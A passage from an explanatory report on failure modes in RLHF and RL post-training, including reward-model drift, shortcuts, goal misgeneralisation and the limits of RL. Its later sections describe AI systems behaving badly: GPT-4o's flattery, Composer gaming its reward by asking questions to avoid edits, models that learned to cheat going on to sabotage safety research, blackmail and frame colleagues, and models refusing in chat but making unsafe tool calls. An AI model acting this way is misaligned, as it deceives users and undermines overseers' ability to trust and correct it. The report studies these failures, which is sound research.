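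Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, puts an estimate of the missing term back. In its simplest form, it adds to each answer's score

−γ(R − U)‖∇R‖²

where R is the reward model's score, U the true value, and γ the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's weights, and so how much retraining on that answer would change it. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them.

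Developers need a reward model because they don't know U. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a version that compares two successive reward models. If an answer scores lower under the newer model, the earlier one probably overrated it, so the method subtracts points.

In a simulation where the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, standard training first approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Ordinary changes to standard training also helped. Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the drift. Keeping every past label did too, and brought standard training close to the best point. Enlarging the store of recent labels from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

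The length example is similar. If the reward model awards wy + by², and people's ratings of both one-paragraph and two-paragraph answers are kept, the only fit is w = 4 and b = −1. This matches people's valuation exactly, and standard training stops at two paragraphs. Collapse therefore seems most likely when the reward model is too simple for the preferences it must represent, or does not retain what it learned in earlier rounds. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooled data and larger reward models did better.

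The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit that shifts smoothly as the data change. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points during training in their simulation, and it failed at all of them. A version of the correction that used the full curvature of the loss still pointed in nearly the same direction as the simplified version, so the method may tolerate the violation, at least in a network that small.

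They also tried the correction on a 1-billion-parameter language model. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the best score. Another language model then judged the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Version compared with standard RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
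|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without access | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Developers could use only the version without access to the true preferences, and its advantage is small. Its win rate falls to 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. All the training runs used a single random seed, so the difference could partly reflect chance in training, which a significance test across questions doesn't measure. The version with access uses the true preferences to pick its answers, so some of its lead may come from that information rather than from foresight.

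The "true preferences" are also an odd match for a test of truthfulness, because they measured how probable each answer was under a frozen copy of the policy's starting model. A correction that favours probable answers may improve truthfulness partly by keeping the policy close to where it began. The theory gives a good reason to worry about standard repeated RLHF, but this experiment is only weak evidence that the correction works in large models.

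### When people reward the wrong thing

The labelling errors that Coste and colleagues introduced were random, and random errors average out. If each labeller has a 75% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of five will choose it about 90% of the time. But if 75% of people prefer a flattering answer to a more useful one, a majority of five will choose the flattering answer just as often. Collecting more labels then makes the reward model more likely to score the flattering answer higher. Experiments with a gold model can't reveal this problem, because they define the gold model's scores as correct.

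The best-known case in a real product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward and made the model flattering. OpenAI later explained that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the existing signals had been limiting the flattery.

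Training can favour flattery even when no reward signal is absurd. In a hypothetical case, the main reward model scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores it half a point higher. If both signals have equal weight, the frank answer wins by half a point. If the clicks count three times as much, the flattering answer wins by half a point, and every further round of training pushes the model towards it. A thumbs-down may still be good evidence that an answer went wrong.

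In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job might give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and regret the decision a year later, but the reward model receives only the immediate reaction. OpenAI also said, in a passage that Constellation Research quotes, that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The deployment environment had thus shifted towards questions on which immediate approval is a poor guide.

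The checks before release were also too narrow. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style and given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

After users complained, OpenAI restored an earlier version, which Constellation Research says took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its training and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from flattery. The correction came from people who judged the model's behavior as a whole, not from another round of the clicks on individual answers that had helped cause the problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

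### Can each reward hack serve as a bug report?

Cursor also trains on its users' behaviour, but is more optimistic. Jackson and colleagues concede that training Composer on live use raises the risk of reward hacking, because the model might exploit any step in collecting data and turning them into a score. But they argue that live use also makes hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. They write that "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", which the company can use to improve its training.

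Their first example is the invalid tool commands described earlier, which Composer issued on tasks it was likely to fail. Their second involves clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and code it didn't write could not lower its score, so it learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to discourage questions, even when Composer rarely made edits.

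Suppose that a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1, and a question 0. Asking then scores better on average than editing whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good, even if the request is clear. If a question scored −0.2 instead, editing would score better whenever that chance was above 40%. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, is rewarded similarly, with a score of 0 for showing nothing. Its incentive to hold back is deliberate, since an unwanted suggestion is distracting and the user can just keep typing. The same incentive is a loophole for an agent asked to change a program, because the user needs the change.

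Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour. The fast loop succeeded here, but Cursor says that monitoring caught the problem and doesn't mention complaints from users. A clarifying question looks polite and careful, so a user who receives one can't tell that the model is avoiding a penalty. The pattern is visible only in data from many users.

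Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must by definition produce a better model. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want, and the company's figures can't establish whether the reward captures it. In the live comparison, more edits stayed in the code and users sent fewer dissatisfied replies, but Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has looked at it closely, and training still counts it as a success if a security flaw is found in it months later.

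A hack reveals a flaw in the feedback only if a user or a monitor notices it. Broken commands are obvious in the logs, and a fall in editing is visible if someone charts it. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to catch because it raised the approval figures OpenAI was relying on, but it was obvious enough for the public to recognise. Users wouldn't complain about a confident error they can't detect, or click thumbs-down on it.

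Companies can only publish examples of reward hacking that somebody noticed, so these examples are little help in estimating how many others exist. When developers notice a hack and fix the reward, training stops reinforcing it, but the hacks they miss are still rewarded and become more frequent. Suppose a training loop produces four new hacks a month, and developers find and fix three of them but miss the fourth. After a year, they will have closed 36 bug reports and have none outstanding, but the model will have 12 hacks that training is still reinforcing.

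Longer tasks will change what users can notice. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks. They think the feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with hacks that spoil the result, but it will help less with shortcuts that leave the result looking fine, since the user will have seen fewer of the steps.

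## Can gradient-based training get stuck in a poor solution?

Even if the feedback is right, training can fail to find the behaviour that the feedback favours. It can end at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. It can also nearly stall in a flat region, where the slope towards a better solution is very slight. Or it can reach a very low loss with a model that relies on the wrong feature of its inputs, and the measured objective then creates no pressure to change the model. In large networks, local minima now seem to be the least serious of these problems.

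### Why researchers worry less about local minima

A point where the loss has zero slope is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If it curves upward in some directions and downward in others, the point is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, and gradient descent can leave it by going down. If each of 20 directions were independently and equally likely to curve up or down, all 20 would curve up at only about one in a million such points. Large networks have billions of weights, so on the same assumption local minima would be far rarer.

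*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014) argues from statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments that saddle points are a greater obstacle than local minima in high dimensions. Plateaus of high error surround saddle points, and training can slow down so much there that it seems to have reached a local minimum.

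In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues separately found that simple paths of low loss connect the solutions that ordinary training reaches, a property called mode connectivity. The good solutions therefore look more like one connected region than a set of separate ones. This helps to explain why Suggala and Netrapalli could treat near-perfect optimisation as a reasonable assumption.

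But these results are about training loss, and models with the same training loss can have different dispositions. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, one network can recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass, and both will label the set correctly. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) showed that curved low-loss paths also connect networks that rely on different features. So there may be no barrier between the grass detector and the shape detector, but training also has no gradient to follow from one to the other.

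This complicates the three-part split of the mismatch, which treated the best fit to the feedback as a single model. When several models fit equally well, we can define f_old as the one with the lowest intended loss. A grass detector then has a large optimisation error even though its measured loss can't fall further.

### How a shortcut uses up the gradient

For a choice between two labels, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m measures how strongly the network's output favours the correct label. The size of the loss's slope is 1/(1 + exp(m)). When the output favours neither label, m is 0 and the slope's size is 0.5. Once grass alone brings m to 5, it falls to about 0.0067, roughly 75 times smaller. This factor multiplies the update to every weight, so the weights that could learn the cow's shape barely change.

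*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analysed a class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some, and showed that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane and a small network of 500 hidden units. The network learned to use both coordinates when it needed both to separate the two classes. After a slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate sufficient, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimisation algorithm all failed to change this.

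New feedback can restore the gradient if it includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A photograph of a horse on grass might have m = −5, which gives a slope of 0.993, about 150 times the slope at m = 5. Deployment may supply such cases, as Christiano expects, but somebody has to notice the errors and provide the correct labels.

### Can fine-tuning replace the shortcut?

Examples that merely lack the shortcut are much less useful. Lubana and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and added a small box whose position revealed the class. In one version, 60% of the training pictures had a box. After training a network on this version, they fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes and tested its accuracy in four conditions. In the last condition, they kept the box but replaced the picture with one from another class, and counted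 an answer as correct if it matched the class indicated by the box.

| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium step size | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

Developers who tested the ordinarily fine-tuned network on pictures without boxes would have been satisfied with it. But when a picture contained a box, the network still followed the box, even if the picture showed something else. None of the 2,500 new pictures contained a box, so fine-tuning on them did not penalise this tendency.

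Larger step sizes broke the reliance on the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such steps are likely to distort much of what the network has learned, which would defeat the purpose of starting from a trained network. Fine-tuning also worked when every original picture had contained a box, because the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves that it could reuse.

Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. The first raises the loss, up to a set limit, at random points on the straight line between the old and new weights. They had found that networks without a low-loss straight line between them rely on different features, so this term pushes the network away from the features it relied on before. The second term makes the network's average internal response to each class more similar with and without the box. In the table, the resulting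 network ignores the box almost completely.

The method requires developers to know what the shortcut is and to have data both with and without it. It also worked less well on harder problems. On a version with 100 classes, where 90% of the original pictures had a cue, the network followed the cue rather than the picture 46.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Actions the policy rarely tries

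In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so an action that it rarely takes has little effect on the gradient, however good the action is. Suppose that a policy chooses between two actions and that the better one has an advantage of Δ, meaning that it scores Δ more on average. A single adjustable number θ, called a logit, sets the probability of the better action, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The average score is Δp plus a constant, and p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the average score is Δp(1 − p). If θ follows this slope exactly, then

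dp/dt = p(1 − p) × Δp(1 − p) = Δp²(1 − p)²

Here t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. When p is small, the right-hand side is roughly Δp², and the policy takes about 1/(Δp) to escape its starting point. This is about 100/Δ from p = 0.01 and about 10,000/Δ from p = 0.0001. In the slower case, raising p from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes about half of that time. The score would appear to plateau even though the gradient points in the right direction throughout.

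Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes the problem worse. With p = 0.0001 and 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) that the better action never appears, in which case the data contain no evidence that it is better. This is less of a problem for a product with many requests. If Cursor's Tab model faced the same choice in each of its 400 million daily requests, it would take the better action about 40,000 times a day. But these would still be only one in 10,000 examples, so the average gradient would be just as small.

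An exact gradient update can make the best answer less likely when there are three possible answers, but not when there are two. The standard update changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. The table shows one exact update with a step size of 1, starting from an average score of 0.82.

| Answer | Score | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
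|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | +0.018 | 9.7% |
| Decent | 0.9 | 80% | +0.064 | 81.5% |
| Useless | 0 | 10% | −0.082 | 8.8% |

The average score rises to 0.83, but the best answer becomes less likely because the decent answer is so common that its logit grows faster.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this decline can be severe. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients, training drives that probability close to zero while the score keeps improving, and then stalls on a long plateau. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as developers require a policy closer to the optimum.

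A KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point doesn't prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy become nearly optimal, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best answer has fallen almost to zero. Huang and colleagues chose their example to be difficult, so the theorem proves that the collapse can happen but not that it is common.

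### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much these limits matter for language models. The disagreement is mostly about training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Both sides use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

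pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, so that across the two problems its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first probability to 90% and reduces the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

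*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than the base models they started from when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

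Lucky guesses could in principle explain the base models' successes, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models could solve. The base model answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The researchers concluded that training makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones.

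One reply was that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on about 136,000 problems in five areas. Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but this measure can't show whether the solutions were new.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at NVIDIA, tested models from this line of work with thousands of attempts per problem. One model solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Chance would move some problems in each direction, but is unlikely to produce such a lopsided count. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base and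 trained models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three kinds of puzzle, however, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

The clearest evidence for new solutions comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none in 128 attempts each. Ordinary training, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress because every attempt scored zero. They then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed. This raised its success rate, though to less than 1%, and they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

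The same recipe failed on a harder family, where the success rate stayed at zero. The 128 failures don't prove that a solution was absent from the base model, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Sun and colleagues did show that reinforcement learning can make a solution reliable when it was too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

Studies from 2026 mostly support a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also found that sustained training produces a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

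*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, all of which write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into finishing before the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts. On physics problems, at the length limits used in training, finishing in time added an average of 1.7 percentage points, being right more often added 2.6, and newly solved problems added 0.3. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 points, after subtracting those that only the earlier model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

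All these starting models had already learned from stronger models' reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. The studies also cover only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the debate unresolved.

For most users, it doesn't matter whether a solution is new. They usually see one answer, so raising first-attempt success from 12% to 96% greatly reduces the mismatch. Whether a solution is new matters more for later rounds of training, because the deployment environment may change and users may then need answers that earlier training has made too rare to sample.

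### What helps

Developers can sample more attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of producing a good answer, 16 attempts have about a 3% chance of including one, and 512 have about a 64% chance. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem and continued training it with 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, whereas further training with 16 attempts lowered them.

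Larger groups also protect good answers that the policy already gives. When an update rewards the correct answers in a sample, it can lower the probability of correct answers that the sample missed. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, very large groups eliminated these losses. But a company that trains on live use can't show each customer 512 answers, so large groups suit simulated tasks better. Raising the randomness of sampling doesn't require more answers, but the NVIDIA team found that it only delayed the loss of variety in the model's answers.

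Demonstrations avoid most of the wait. If developers train the policy to imitate demonstrations of the better action, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to θ has size 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small. The two-action policy then takes about 5.6 units of time to get from p = 0.01 to 0.5, compared with roughly 100 for reinforcement learning with Δ = 1. Starting from p = 0.0001, it takes about 10.2, compared with roughly 10,000.

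Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation, using the same starting model and data set. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Developers can also combine the two. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. The method improved results with both 1 and 256 attempts in three families of models. However, it needs a teacher that already has the better solution, and there may not be one in a new deployment environment.

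Varied data help when they address what the model is missing. A model that relies on a shortcut needs examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, while a model stuck on a plateau may benefit from easier problems that share part of the solution. Sun and colleagues got their model to master the target puzzles by first training it on similar puzzles about matching patterns. Equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits didn't help.

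Restarts can help too. Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original policy, which discarded earlier progress, but Huang and colleagues recommend a reset that keeps it. Developers apply a strong KL penalty, which allows only small and safe improvements, and regularly replace the reference policy with the latest version of the policy being trained. Huang and colleagues prove that this avoids the collapse for simplified policies that learn on top of fixed features. The NVIDIA team used similar resets, and one of them restored coding performance after a sharp drop. But the team also reset the optimiser each time and changed the data, the rewards and the number of attempts over its eight training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the overall gain came from updating the reference policy.

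## Does a correction learned in one setting hold in others?

Training data alone can't guarantee that a correction will extend to situations the data don't cover. Suppose a model receives 20 kinds of request and must either comply with or refuse each kind. If the training data cover only 12 of them, complying with or refusing any of the other eight won't affect the training score, so 2⁸ = 256 different policies would all get a perfect score. Which one the model learns depends on which is easiest for the training algorithm to reach, as it did when a network could recognise cows either by their shape or by the grass.

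### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

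Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. On the training levels, running right and fetching the coin earn the same points, so more training on those levels would not favour fetching the coin. In the three-part split of the mismatch, this counts as optimisation error, like the cow classifier's reliance on grass.

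Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably in the tests, and larger shares helped further. A rough calculation suggests why 2% was enough. Suppose an agent that only runs right touches a randomly placed coin by accident 30% of the time. If a share q of the training levels have random coins, this agent loses 10 × 0.7 × q points per level compared with one that always fetches the coin. The loss is zero at q = 0, so training has nothing to correct, but at q = 0.02 it is 0.14 points per level, which gives training a small but consistent signal in favour of fetching the coin.

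The new examples didn't have to cover every position either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels. But a maze game needed much more variety. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Developers can't tell in advance how much variety a task needs.

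Correction may not always require new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it trained on the standard levels and then kept learning on the altered ones without reward information. All these remedies still require developers to have levels in which the coin moves, so they must know that it might move.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

For language models, the main evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers use the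 term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the models with RLHF on chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. At 70%, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of runs before the RLHF would still misbehave in 14% afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

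They found that more varied safety training worked better. They also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model, in the prompts used for reinforcement learning, that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut emergent misalignment by 75–90%. The model still learns to cheat, but it seems less likely to learn that it is the sort of system that misbehaves.

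Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that ordinary tests would miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, which makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero. The rate was 0.41% when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, a format that resembles the flawed code.

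That rate is low, and the later training also seems to have removed most of the hidden misalignment. Mixing good and bad examples in one data set worked much worse. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. The researchers knew to try that format because they had chosen the bad data, but a company that doesn't know its data contain bad examples would have to guess which format to test.

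Reframing can itself create a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With the same prompt in place, the trained model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It did so 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself, so on-policy data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

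### Refusing in words and complying in actions

A similar gap appears in released models that nobody has deliberately trained to misbehave. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of the same requests for plain chat and for a model with tools that could, for instance, make a bank transfer or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests in chat, and how often it made an unsafe tool call after refusing the matched version in chat.

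| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Llama and Qwen refused about equally often in chat, but when the models had tools, Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail. Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

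The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence of a cause inside the models. In four of the five models, a pattern of activity associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all.

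The problem extends beyond small open models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models and found 219 cases in which a model refused in text but attempted a forbidden tool call, even though its instructions stressed safety. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when a language model controls a robot.

### Why the replications disagree

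Bad behaviour, like good behaviour, may not always carry over from one setting to another. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with four open models and coding problems that allowed three cheats. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the worst of these runs they list, misalignment averaged 6.4% across the tests.

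In a second version, the models learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Two of the models never learned to cheat this way, while average misalignment in the two that did ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of it came from a single test, in which the model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, with different random seeds, framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time.

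Reinforcement learning on a wider range of coding tasks, without documents or hints about the cheats, made the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 reward hack frequently but produced essentially no broader misalignment. By contrast, in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found clear broader misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B after training it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues also tested inoculation prompts, on one small model, but the effect was unclear.

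These experiments differ in the model, its earlier training, how it learned about the cheats, and how many different cheats it could use, so comparing them can't show which differences matter. A model told in advance about "reward hacking" may learn to see itself as a cheat, while a model that finds varied loopholes by trial and error may learn only a set of tricks. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result therefore shows that a narrow fault can spread widely, but not how often this happens.

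Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread before reinforcement learning began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model's answers then supported this view, even in debates designed to change them. But after the model learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

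Anyone who predicted the effect of further training from the model's stated views would therefore have been wrong. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and bad character. Documents that instead linked cheating to a new set of opinions did steer the model as intended. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had more success with a similar approach. With one of its collections of documents, misalignment stayed near zero outside the reframed context in every run on a single task, but persisted within it.

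### Training on the test and training on the reasons

Developers can train a model on the situations where they have seen it fail. Anthropic did this for a test in which a model can resort to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. One method Anthropic studied was training on ethical dilemmas that resembled the test. Anthropic found that this lowered the measured blackmail rate but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. It considers such training risky because the training removes little of the misalignment while making it harder to detect with the test.

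Other training generalised better. Claude's conduct improved after training on documents about its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how it should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems acting admirably. In related work, Anthropic trained models first on material about the principles they should follow and then on simple, single-turn conversations, and their behaviour improved in complex agentic settings too. So training on chat can carry over to agentic work, at least when the model has already learned the principles behind the examples.

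### Automated fixes for ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find corrections that generalise. Each group of agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure in a small open model. The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- power seeking and reward hacking
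- social bias and privacy violations
- compliance with jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request
- obedience to prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads

An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

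closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

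The fixes worked fairly well outside these benchmarks. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another over several turns of conversation, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. Petri is the cleaner test, because they had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to examine further. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

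The agents' best methods also beat the ideas that 28 experienced researchers proposed for seven of the failures. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. That model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so this is weaker evidence that the fixes generalise.

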